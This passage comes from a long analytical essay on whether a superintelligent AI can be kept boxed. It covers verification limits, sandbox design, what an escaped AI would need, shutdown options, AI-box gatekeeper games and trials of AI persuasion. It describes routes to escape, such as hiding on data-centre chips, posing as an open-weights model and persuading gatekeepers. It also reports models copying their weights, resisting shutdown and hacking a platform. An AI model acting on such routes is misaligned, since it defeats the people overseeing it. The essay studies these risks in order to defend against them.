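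Fox disputes the mathematics on other grounds. Alfonseca and colleagues draw on a theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953, which extends the halting result to any non-trivial question about what outputs a program gives for its inputs. But Fox suspects that containment also depends on how the program computes, which Rice's theorem does not cover. A machine could write a secret in its memory, erase it and then give an innocent answer, and anyone watching the memory would learn the secret. The example also casts doubt on step 2 of the proof, which assumes that merely running T harms nobody. Fox concludes that the question is still open, although he sees reasons to expect that no general procedure exists. One reason is that an AI might persuade a person to reprogram it.

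### An AI too complex to check

Alfonseca and colleagues considered formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a particular program meets a specification. They argued that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. People would want a superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and a program restricted in this way could not handle such problems.

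CSER replied that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people care about are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, and we would hardly call people unpredictable in principle. But CSER conceded that an AI might still be unpredictable in practice, which seems a more serious difficulty than the theorem. A large model contains hundreds of billions of learned numbers, and nobody can work out from them everything it might do. A verifier would also need a precise definition of harm to humans, which Alfonseca and colleagues assume for the sake of argument.

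Even tiny programs can be very hard to analyse. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of the busy beaver. Among all simple computing machines with the same number of internal states, it is the one that writes the most symbols before it stops. When they wrote, researchers believed that about 40 five-state machines ran forever but had not proved it. Mathematicians settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. So people can decide particular cases without a general method, but this one took decades, even though the machines are far simpler than any AI.

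A barrier avoids this problem because its designers need to understand only the barrier. The problem returns when the keepers use the AI's output. Even if a proof guaranteed that an AI could reach the world only through one text channel, somebody would still have to decide whether to follow the advice in the text. They would need something like Harm to decide without error.

### Whether containment has to be perfect

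Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that nobody can fully control an advanced AI, by boxing or any other means. He points out that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in it, but that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that AI control is solvable. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could also handle the easier cases. He concludes that the best we can hope for is "Safer AI", which will never be 100% safe, and he considers this insufficient when humanity's existence is at stake. Haider also argues that containment is impossible, taking the halting problem and related results as proof, and defines complete control as full predictability together with total adherence to safety requirements.

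The step from "never 100% safe" to "not safe enough" is weak, because the total risk can stay low without any single chance of failure reaching zero. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves say that judging whether a machine is harmful would, at best, have an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate. Careful institutions would gladly accept that. Yampolskiy has a stronger argument when he doubts that anyone knows how to make the chance of failure so low for an AI that improves itself.

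Yampolskiy sees some use in boxes. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), he proposed a protocol for more secure confinement that might delay the harm while people benefited from the AI. In *The AI containment problem*, he calls long-term, secure confinement unlikely but hopes such a protocol would give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution.

He, Babcock and Kramár take the same view in their guidelines, where they propose containment as a tool for developing AIs that will not need it. One property they hope to test in the box is corrigibility, meaning that an AI helps its creators find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist. Experience with software suggests that developers are very unlikely to get this right on the first try, so the box is meant to contain the early attempts.

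Every major sandboxing product that Babcock and colleagues looked at had critical flaws that people had discovered in the previous two years. They thought developers could probably fix all the flaws that are easy for a human to find, but they saw no reason to believe that any of these products would ever withstand a smarter-than-human intelligence. They therefore relied on overlapping layers with alarms. Without the alarms, an AI could keep trying and build on its progress.

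The guidelines include no estimate of how much all this would reduce p. The benefit is clearest for AIs near human level, which may make clumsy escape attempts that an alarm would catch. If developers use the time to make the next AI more trustworthy, they also depend less on the next box. But if they use it only to build a stronger AI, they gain very little, because the next box has to hold something harder to contain.

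### Verified isolation in 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals aim to prove properties of the barrier rather than of the AI. Their usual precedent is seL4, a small operating-system core whose developers published a proof in 2009 that the code does what its specification requires. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that developers might also be able to verify a lightweight operating system and hypervisor (software that keeps other programs in separate compartments) for AI computers.

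*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) describes a design for a whole box along these lines. On an ordinary computer, the hypervisor and the programs it guards share processors, so one can sometimes pick up traces of what the other is doing. In Guillotine, the AI and the hypervisor run on separate processors, and the AI's processors have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory. This removes many covert channels. It also simplifies the hypervisor, which makes a proof more feasible. Mickens and colleagues say that the hypervisor should have one, and that preventing existential risks would justify the labour.

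Even in this design, the proof would cover only one part of the box. The hypervisor sends its observations to a separate misbehaviour detector, and either the detector or the human administrators can make it tighten the AI's isolation. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as a black box and only sketch how it might work, so the part that judges harm has no proof. In case everything else fails, they add physical measures such as disconnecting the network cables or flooding the data centre. They also want laws that require potentially dangerous models to run on Guillotine, because it can't contain an AI that somebody runs elsewhere.

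Actual practice seems to be far behind such designs. Blain (2026), in *Mythos and the Unverified Cage*, argues that the sandbox code around the leading models has not been formally verified and should be. Blain works for the company behind the tool he presents. The tool looks for one family of arithmetic errors, and either finds an input that triggers the error or proves that none exists within stated limits. He reports such errors in widely used software, including two NASA flight software frameworks. But the published checks cover short extracts and leave out much of the surrounding program. Ruling out one kind of error in an extract is useful, but it is far from proving that a sandbox isolates what is inside it.

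A full proof of isolation would matter a great deal to the argument about many systems, because the chance of failure from the flaws it covers would be zero for the thousandth AI as well as the first, and would not rise as the AIs became more capable. Neither experience nor testing can establish that. However, the proof would depend on the hardware working as its designers describe and on a definition of isolation that includes every channel that matters, a difficulty Lampson already faced in 1973. If either assumption is wrong, every laboratory that copied the verified design has the same flaw in its box, and a transhuman AI in any of them might find it.

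## Would one escape be enough?

After a box fails, everything depends on what the AI can do outside it and whether anyone can stop it. Premise 4 states that a single free transhuman AI could do harm that nobody can undo. For an AI to take over the world, several things have to happen after the escape. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) groups most of them under "autonomous replication": making money, acquiring computers, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to security measures. The whole chain looks like this:

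1. The AI keeps running. It has to take its weights (the learned parameters) with it or keep control of the computers it is already on, and it needs enough hardware to run.
2. It gains money and computing power. This assumes that it can earn or steal them without anyone working out what it is, or that the people who do work it out don't mind.
3. It avoids shutdown. Either nobody finds all the copies, or the people who find them can't or won't switch them off.
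4. It outpaces everyone who opposes it, including people who have AIs of their own.

The second link may be the easiest. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that access to cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, because an AI can easily exchange it for goods and services, including computing power.

An AI could also do irreversible harm without completing the chain. If it released an engineered pathogen, it would not need to keep control of the world's computers or defeat other AIs. But most of the debate has been about takeover, which requires all four links.

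### The first critical try

Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that people must get AI right on the first critical try, meaning the first time anyone runs an AI intelligent enough to be dangerous. In his view, an AI at that level with the wrong goals would kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again. Developers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but he expected many of the problems to appear only at the dangerous level.

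He and Nate Soares made the same argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a passage in which they separate the time Before an AI can kill everyone from the time After. They argue that developers have to give the AI the right goals Before, and that those goals have to still hold After, in conditions that nobody could test. A commenter on the post grants that weaker AIs might rebel early and so give a warning, as in the future Sotala described, but argues that an AI 95% sure of winning would still be a new situation.

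A common objection is that AI develops gradually and most failures are small, so people will get many tries. Yudkowsky answers in a later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, that people can get many tries at parts of a problem and still have only one chance at the whole. A shoe company can redesign its shoes many times, but it gets only one chance to succeed as a start-up. In 1940, France could lose any number of skirmishes without losing the war, but when the German army came through the Ardennes forest, where the French had left a gap in the Maginot Line fortifications, France fell before it could apply the lesson.

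The essay is right that a project can allow only one try even if its parts allow many. Whether containing AI is such a project depends on whether anyone would be left who could reverse an escape. The defeat in the French example was not final, because France's allies fought on and the country was free again about four years later.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an advantage that nobody can reverse a "decisive strategic advantage". In 2014 he defined it as a level of advantage that would let an AI "achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Barrett and Baum, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, 2016). Bostrom argued that nobody could deter an AI in that position. Deterrence might fail even earlier. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect once an AI can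 copy itself and secure its own computing power or energy.

Bostrom had in mind an AI far more intelligent than people. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could win through numbers. He estimates that whoever trains the first such AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to buy hardware for more. People could unplug the servers, but Karnofsky expects the AIs to obtain others that are safe from shutdown. They might recruit people to rent property for them, or make a company's server farm appear to be doing its normal work.

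Karnofsky's estimate assumes that the AIs can use the computers that trained them, whereas a single escaped copy would start with far less computing power. In his main scenario, companies have spread AIs throughout the economy, and the AIs turn on people together. That scenario is a good reason to worry about uncontained AIs, but it is weaker evidence that one escape would be enough if most AIs stayed contained. Karnofsky also considers a world with few AIs, which he thinks may be even more dangerous, because a single AI could copy itself with little competition for server space.

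### How far ahead one AI could get

The fourth link requires the escaped AI to be well ahead of everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that any AI would suddenly gain such a lead, and he debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008 in blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that repeatedly uses its tools to improve those tools until it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

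The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without displacing much. Hanson's explanation was that good tools take thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. A small team or a single AI would lack most of those insights.

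Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap tends to be wide if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if each win makes the next one easier. It tends to be narrow if information leaks, if competitors share standards or if they need one another's products.

Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output is used to improve the competitor itself. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. He also pointed out that an AI that seized the poorly defended computers on the Internet could then defend them against other AIs. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would build on their successes any more than human teams with tools do.

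Engelbart's team is a weak precedent for an AI that does its own research, because people still had to think of every improvement to his tools. Hanson's point about leaks has held up better. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) describes a strong record of people copying, leaking and stealing AI models, and several developers publish theirs openly. Leaks keep competitors close in capability, so one AI is less likely to dominate the others, but they also give more people access to dangerous AIs.

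Eric Drexler, whose faith in confinement Vinge had attacked, later described a form of AI in which an escape would be less dangerous. In his 2019 account of "comprehensive AI services", superhuman ability comes from many separate systems, each doing a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a chip. None needs long-term goals of its own. A chip-design system that got loose would have no plan to take over the world, and the people looking for it could use all the other services. However, customers also want agents that carry out long projects on their own, and by 2026 developers were selling them.

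Other AIs could also help stop an escaped one, an approach Barrett and Baum call AI enforcement. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, urges the United States to build AI systems that fight back against malicious ones. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* contrasts the box, which stops an AI at the source, with defences that stop it when it tries to do harm. If such defences were good enough, it would hardly matter how many boxes failed. They would also work against an AI that faithfully obeys a terrorist or a rogue state, and against openly published models.

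Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AIs protects nobody if the AIs prefer to cooperate with one another against people. This seems most likely if the defenders are copies or close relatives of the AI they are hunting. Using AIs as defenders also conflicts with boxing, because an AI that patrols the world's networks needs the kind of access that a box is meant to deny. If institutions keep every transhuman AI locked up, they have only weaker AIs to send after one that escapes.

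### Hardware that somebody would notice

Early discussions of boxing often pictured an AI as an ordinary program that could hide on other people's computers. In *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, the software engineer Goedecke argues that today's leading models are too big for this. He guesses that Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, needs 20 or 30 top-end AI chips to run. Few data centres could host it, and somebody would notice because it would occupy millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

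This makes the first link much harder for a model like Mythos, though not impossible. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 30 chips are 0.03% of the total, and an AI that controlled the monitoring software might be able to hide them. Engineers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less hardware, and a transhuman AI might find more.

But it is hard for an AI to hide and grow at the same time. Thirty chips might go unnoticed, but they are not much use against the world's other AIs. To outpace those AIs, it needs far more hardware, and every theft or purchase risks detection. Companies that rent out computing power could check their customers' identities, although the AI might pay people to rent on its behalf.

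Goedecke suggests that the AI could get around the hardware problem by passing itself off as a new open-weights model. Companies would then host it willingly, and their customers would pay for the chips. Its developer would probably recognise it before long, but could not recall the copies. The disguise would help with the first three links but less with the fourth, because the copies would be busy with customers' work, would not remember escaping, and might have no shared plan.

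If a developer publishes an AI's weights, the AI does not need to trick anyone to escape. Further training can remove a published model's safeguards, and an AI Frontiers article reports that someone did this to Meta's Llama 2 for about $200 in server fees. The article compares a freed AI to invasive species such as the cane toad or kudzu, which have proved extremely hard to eradicate once established.

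### Shutting down an escaped AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) judged that AI agents could not yet operate on their own long enough for a loss of control. Agents had persisted despite shutdown attempts only in the laboratory. In one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to new servers. But the report added that the length of time agents could work on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

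According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, by August OpenAI's most powerful models had spent four days on the Internet unchecked and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. An AI operating worldwide depends on data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power. Responders can contain it by cutting off some of these, starting with individual machines and going as far as national networks or power grids. They then have to remove the AI before turning everything back on, because dormant copies could restart the incident.

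The harshest measures could themselves be catastrophic, since people depend on the same power and networks as the AI, so governments might hesitate until it was too late. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing food and medicine supplies for a long shutdown, so that leaders would be more willing to order one. Other preparations, such as physical switches that let people shut down energy infrastructure quickly, could make a shutdown possible where it otherwise wouldn't be, though still harmful. These rely on physical limits that a superintelligence can't get around, so nobody would have to outwit it.

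Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, examined what the United States could do alone against an AI that had already spread around the world. He looked at these options:

- Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses. Vermeer estimates that strong coverage of even a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. Many data centres might survive because buildings provide shielding, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack.
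- The Internet has no central off switch. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses would stop most people, but a capable AI could use the numbers directly.
- Specialised AI programs could hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. They remain speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

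Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable, so prevention is extremely important. But he deliberately studied the worst case. If responders know where the AI is, he thinks cutting power to a data centre or a region would be a better option. Much therefore depends on whether they find it before it spreads.

Developers have started to prepare for this. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a system at OpenAI in which one AI watches others and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says the system would have alerted staff more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face. Researchers at Anthropic ran ten monitoring trials on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed the same 20 attacks in all ten trials, and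 caught only eight of the 40 every time.

This kind of monitoring covers an AI on its developer's own computers but may not reach one that has copied itself elsewhere. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips stop working without a valid licence, which would let people cut off an AI on somebody else's hardware. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need to be made harder to bypass, and that countries would have to agree to put it in every cutting-edge chip.

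Responders may also lose time working out what has happened. In RAND's exercise *Infinite Potential*, participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of the main things they needed to know was who was responsible. An AI that made its attacks look like a foreign government's might gain days.

### Measures inside and outside the box

Barrett and Baum offer a way to put these disputes together. They use a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. In their tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions:

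- An AI can become superintelligent by improving itself.
- Somebody builds an AI that can do this.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to give the AI safe goals.
- The AI does not arrive at safe goals by itself.
- Nobody deters it.

Containment here includes anything that keeps a superintelligence from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. One form is confinement, the box, which restricts the AI itself. AI enforcement and the enhancement of human abilities work from outside. A footnote mentions other measures by the rest of society, but the model does not include them. Most of what Gruetzemacher and Vermeer discuss would fall among those measures.

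Barrett and Baum describe the containment branch in two inconsistent ways. They first write that it fails if either the limits on self-improvement or the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, then that both must fail. If the two safeguards fail independently, with chances of 50% and 10%, the branch has a 55% chance of failing under the first version and 5% under the second. The second version makes more sense because an AI must both become superintelligent and escape before it can gain the advantage.

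The tree contains no probabilities, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose somebody has built a transhuman AI with unsafe goals, and that there is a 5% chance that they don't box it and a 10% chance that it escapes if they do. The chance that it ends up free is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5%.

Suppose the AI, once free, has an 80% chance of keeping itself running, then a 50% chance of gaining enough money and hardware, a 50% chance of avoiding shutdown and a 20% chance of outpacing its opponents. The product, 4%, is r, the chance that people do not recover. The chance of disaster from this AI is then 14.5% × 4%, or about 0.6%.

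| | Disaster from one AI | At least one disaster from 100 AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.58% | 44% |
| Boxes fail half as often | 0.39% | 32% |
| AIs avoid shutdown half as often | 0.29% | 25% |
| One AI in 25 can do everything | 4% | 98% |

Better shutdown helps more than better boxes in this example because shutdown also works against AIs that nobody boxed. But even a 96% chance of recovering from each escape leaves a 44% chance of disaster over 100 AIs.

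In the bottom row, the links are not independent. Suppose that one AI in 25 is capable enough to get out of any box and complete every link, while the other 24 always fail at some link. The average r is still 4%, but the chance of disaster is about seven times higher, and neither better boxes nor better shutdown reduces it. This is probably more realistic for transhuman AI, since the skills that help an AI escape also help it survive.

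Whether premise 4 is true therefore depends on what the escaped AI can do. An AI that can run on little hardware, or get other people to host it, may be impossible to eradicate. That alone might make it only a lasting nuisance, like a computer virus. The premise is true if the AI can also improve itself much faster than its rivals improve, or make a weapon that kills vast numbers of people. It would need robots to keep the power stations and chip factories running only if it were trying to survive without people.

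One escape would not be enough if the AI needs a conspicuous amount of hardware, can't build a weapon that no defence can stop, and faces defenders who have comparable AIs and many more chips. The same AI could therefore be unstoppable if it escaped while it was the most capable in the world, but manageable two years later, when its opponents had better ones. If defence by other AIs works, only the boxes around the few most capable systems at any time must never fail. But every AI that can build an unstoppable weapon on its own has to stay boxed, even after others overtake it.

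## People as the weak point: gatekeeper experiments and the pressure to release

Keeping an AI in a box for as long as it exists depends on people who keep refusing to let it out. The AI might persuade them to release it, or they might decide, without any trickery, that they want what it could do for them outside.

### Yudkowsky's games

Yudkowsky's imaginary conversation about sealed hardware resembled real ones he kept having. When he told people that a transhuman AI could take over a human mind through a text-only terminal, they answered that they couldn't imagine anything even such an AI could say to change their minds. So he proposed an experiment in which he would play the AI and the other person would play the gatekeeper, in a private chat channel, for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could resolve, as firmly and as far in advance as they liked, to keep the box shut. If Yudkowsky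 failed to get out, he would pay the gatekeeper $10.

Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002, and David McFadzean did so in July for $20. Both let him out. The players had agreed on nothing beforehand except secrecy and the two-hour minimum, so Yudkowsky then wrote a fuller set of rules for anyone who wanted to repeat the test. These are the main ones:

- The person playing the AI can't offer or threaten anything in the real world. The AI may promise the gatekeeper the moon and the stars, but the player may not promise them $100.
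- The gatekeeper has to let the AI out knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking them into typing the words doesn't count. Nor does getting them to accept a blueprint or a limited Internet connection that a real AI could use to get loose.
- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up. Otherwise they can resist in any way they like, including by being illogical, dropping out of character or simply refusing.
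- The AI player decides the result of any test inside the game. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can produce one, and it works. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the week passes at once.
- There is one gatekeeper, who has both the power and the right to open the box and may not consult friends during the game.
- Neither player ever reveals what they said, unless both agree.

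Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because anyone who read the transcript could say that the winning argument would not have worked on them. Secrecy makes the result harder to dismiss in this way, but it also keeps outsiders from learning why the gatekeepers gave in. He has said only that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way".

He described three more games in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008). People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, as gatekeepers, to let him out, and he first checked that they could afford to lose the money. He won one game, lost the next two and then stopped, because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

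The gatekeeper who lost that one high-stakes game later wrote that they had entered it determined to ignore the money because they were curious about Yudkowsky's methods. They doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win, and still favoured boxing AIs where it made sense. If this account is right, all three of Yudkowsky's wins came against people who had little to lose or had decided not to care.

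A real gatekeeper would have far more at stake than a few thousand dollars, but a real AI would also have far more to offer. In the game, the gatekeeper's only real incentive is to refuse, because the money is real and the cure for cancer is imaginary. A real AI might offer a real cure, so the two losses are weak evidence of how a gatekeeper would respond to one.

### What other players add

Justin Corwin played many more games than Yudkowsky. Bloom and Multicore count 26, with no time limit. Corwin approached his opponents himself, whereas Yudkowsky's came to him. Bloom and Multicore report that both men got out in many games but not all. Without the number of Corwin's wins, nobody can calculate his success rate, but his games make it less likely that the results depended on something peculiar to Yudkowsky.

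A player known as Tuxedage finished 2013 with three wins and three losses. One of the wins was as the gatekeeper, according to *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, so the record does not give the AI's success rate. A later account, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, describes a game between two people who lived together and had not announced it in advance. A gatekeeper may find it harder to hold out against a housemate, and players who don't announce a game can leave a dull result unreported.

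### How much the games prove

The games test the strong claim that no words could make a determined gatekeeper open the box. One honest win refutes it. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who recommended boxing and said that no words could make them open the box. He relaxed this policy for the high-stakes games, whose gatekeepers seemed to him merely curious.

Michael Wiik, a member of the mailing list where Yudkowsky announced the rules, called the idea ridiculous and asked what would happen if the AI player lied about following the rules. Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper has the final say on what breaks the rules and must personally announce any defeat. The AI player therefore can't cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, he argued, and getting that consent "shows something in itself". Other people have suspected that the games were fake, but if Yudkowsky had arranged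 his wins, he would hardly have gone on to lose two games.

The games are very weak evidence of how often gatekeepers fail. If Yudkowsky's five games had been a random sample, three wins would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But the sample was not random, since the gatekeepers had volunteered. Some may have wanted the AI to win because they thought the public should worry more about AI, and nobody can check this without transcripts. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

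*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* cites the AI player's three wins in five games and argues that a real AI should do much better than a human, since it would be like a committee of extremely persuasive people working together perfectly at high speed. The point about persuasiveness is fair, but the paper gives the gatekeepers' reward as $10, and so leaves out that both losses came when the stakes were higher.

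*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* raises a more basic doubt. A few hours seems a very short time to wear down someone who can win by saying no. Yudkowsky got out of the imaginary box about half the time, but it seems unlikely that he could talk his way out of a real prison in an afternoon.

The argument about many systems, however, works even if the AI's success rate is far below one half. If a gatekeeper can open the box alone and gives in 1% of the time, better locks cannot bring p below 1%. With 100 such boxes, the chance that at least one gatekeeper gives in is 63%.

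### Committees and guards without keys

Prisons hold people who want to leave, and few of them argue their way out. A contributor called Arenamontanus made this point in *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion Byzantine Laser started on a forum for the role-playing game *Eclipse Phase*. A system with rules, checks on each decision and penalties for disloyal guards, such as a prison, can be much harder to overcome by persuasion than a person. Byzantine Laser suggested giving control of an AI's outside connections to people who have little or no contact with it, so that the people who hear its arguments can't open the box.

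This would defeat the strategy that won Yudkowsky's games. But Arenamontanus pointed out that an AI may not need anyone to free it deliberately, if somebody runs its program on a connected computer or follows advice that looks innocent. The keyholders would have to control those routes too. Prisons also have parole boards, because society intends to release most prisoners eventually, and people who want to use an AI will probably want a similar way to release it.

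Yudkowsky suggested several committee versions of the game but left them for others to try. In one, the AI has to persuade all of the gatekeepers, or a majority. In another, each gatekeeper can physically open the box alone but isn't allowed to without the others' agreement, and the AI can talk to any of them in secret. He also suggested letting the AI win by tricking the gatekeepers into accepting a dangerous gift, with a third person judging whether it had succeeded.

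Anders Sandberg, who later wrote about Oracle AIs, proposed a role-playing scenario in July 2002. A committee, perhaps with some members of the public, would meet face to face while the AI spoke to them through a computer. The setting would give them a reason to keep the AI in. Sandberg considered trying it on his gaming group but worried that it would be too easy, because the group had just accepted a proposal from a posthuman with a bad reputation. Yudkowsky was interested, but wanted any report to make clear that it was role-playing. A role-playing game should give both sides a fair chance, whereas his experiment was meant to find out whether the AI had any chance at all.

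How much a committee helps depends on its voting rule. Suppose that the AI persuades each gatekeeper separately, with the same chance of success each time. With five gatekeepers, the box opens with these probabilities:

| Chance of persuading one person | One gatekeeper | All five must agree | Majority of five | Any of the five can open it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 8% | 68% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.03% | 6% | 67% |

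A majority vote makes the box slightly weaker when the AI can persuade most people, and much stronger when it can't. A committee whose members can each open the box alone is worse than a single gatekeeper in both cases. Requiring everyone to agree helps most, but the very low figures depend on members deciding independently. An argument that works on one member may work on the others, and members who have changed their minds may help persuade their colleagues. The AI could also offer a reward to whoever gives in first.

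### Trials of AI persuasion

Since 2025, researchers have tested how well actual AIs persuade people, using thousands of participants, control groups and published methods. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue. The model tried to persuade them to agree with a statement, and they rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average.

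Compared with a control group, people moved 9.4 points towards the AI's position under average conditions. With the most persuasive model, instructions and training combined, the estimated shift was 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. The models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, which counts against the idea that an AI wins by finding each person's secret weakness, at least for the models of 2025.

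*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared newer models with skilled humans in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The skilled humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AIs still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Across the first two experiments, the AIs averaged 13.9 points, while the highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9. Among people who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the different groups of humans.

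So Yudkowsky was probably right that a human player understates what an AI could do. But changing someone's opinion is very different from getting them to release an AI. The people in these trials had no duty to resist, no training and no colleagues watching, and they lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy. Another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured an action instead of an opinion, though with little money at stake. People could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

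The trial closest to opening a box, *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), is much smaller. It gave 120 people decisions to make with an AI's help, including whether to let the AI into their files. An AI with a hidden goal achieved it 65% of the time, or 30% when a second AI was advising the user. These people had no particular reason to suspect the AI, unlike a gatekeeper, whose job is to suspect it.

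In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political persuasion, the AI was only as persuasive as the human debaters when it had to write messages of human length at human speed. Its advantage without those limits seems to come from making many more claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12. Keepers could therefore slow a boxed AI down and shorten its messages, which would leave it more useful than allowing it only yes-or-no answers.

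The other precaution is to wait. In the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. In the 2026 trials, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. If nobody could open the box until a month after their last conversation with the AI, much of its influence might wear off. The rule would have to prevent the AI from talking to the gatekeeper again during the wait, since a gatekeeper needs to stay persuaded only long enough to open the box.

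Gatekeepers would also be unwise to rely on noticing when the AI lies. In the 2026 trials, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. A transhuman AI might persuade people by a method that the 2026 models lack, and then restricting its speed and making people wait may not be enough.

### Feynman's story

In June 2001, Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, described an imaginary visit to a boxed superintelligence in a post to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Its designer has done his best to make it friendly, but nobody knows whether he succeeded. Wales goes in for 30 minutes with a gun and no key, and threatens to fire all 11 rounds into its processor.

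Carl Feynman replied that it is easy to keep an AI in a box if the aim is never to let it out. But people build an AI because they want to use it, so they eventually have to decide when to release it. He then told a story in which everyone is suspicious of the AI and it gets out anyway.

The AI gives its first visitor stock tips that make him a billionaire. It gives the next one advice that saves her marriage. A mathematician leaves with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. One visitor gains spiritual insights and starts a mass movement, and another leaves with the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia. The AI never asks for its freedom and is always very nice.

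Then the visitors come back. The billionaire offers five billion dollars to let the AI run a mutual fund. The happy wife wants it to counsel other couples by telephone, and the mathematician wants to write to it about further theorems. The guru's followers hold a vigil on the lawn until the AI agrees to see them. The pharmacologist asks for the AI to be given a brain scanner, a chemistry laboratory and some patients, so that it can cure other mental illnesses.

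Even if the keepers refuse to release the AI, their board of directors may agree to, the government may overrule them, or a system administrator may steal a backup tape. Once it is out, the AI soon has billions of dollars, a laboratory, an organised following and the trust of thousands of people. All is well if it really is nice, but by then nobody can do anything about it if it isn't.

Feynman deliberately left mind control out of the story because some of his readers didn't believe in it. Each request is reasonable by itself, and refusing it would leave real people without help. Wales's precautions don't address this. The visitor has no key, but he has a reason to ask for one on the AI's behalf when he gets home, and little reason to shoot the AI when it has just made him rich.

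Yudkowsky's rules exclude almost everything that helps the AI escape in the Feynman story. His gatekeeper has two hours and faces no board of directors or crowd outside, and the AI's gifts don't count as an escape. A gatekeeper who could resist any argument would win Yudkowsky's game but might still fail to contain Feynman's AI.

The story assumes that the keepers pass the AI's gifts to people outside. They could refuse to pass on stock tips, or let the AI work only on mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Fewer people outside would then have a reason to campaign for its release. The story also assumes that good behaviour in the box persuades people that the AI is safe. It may persuade the crowd outside even if the keepers know better.

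### Demand for AI in 2026

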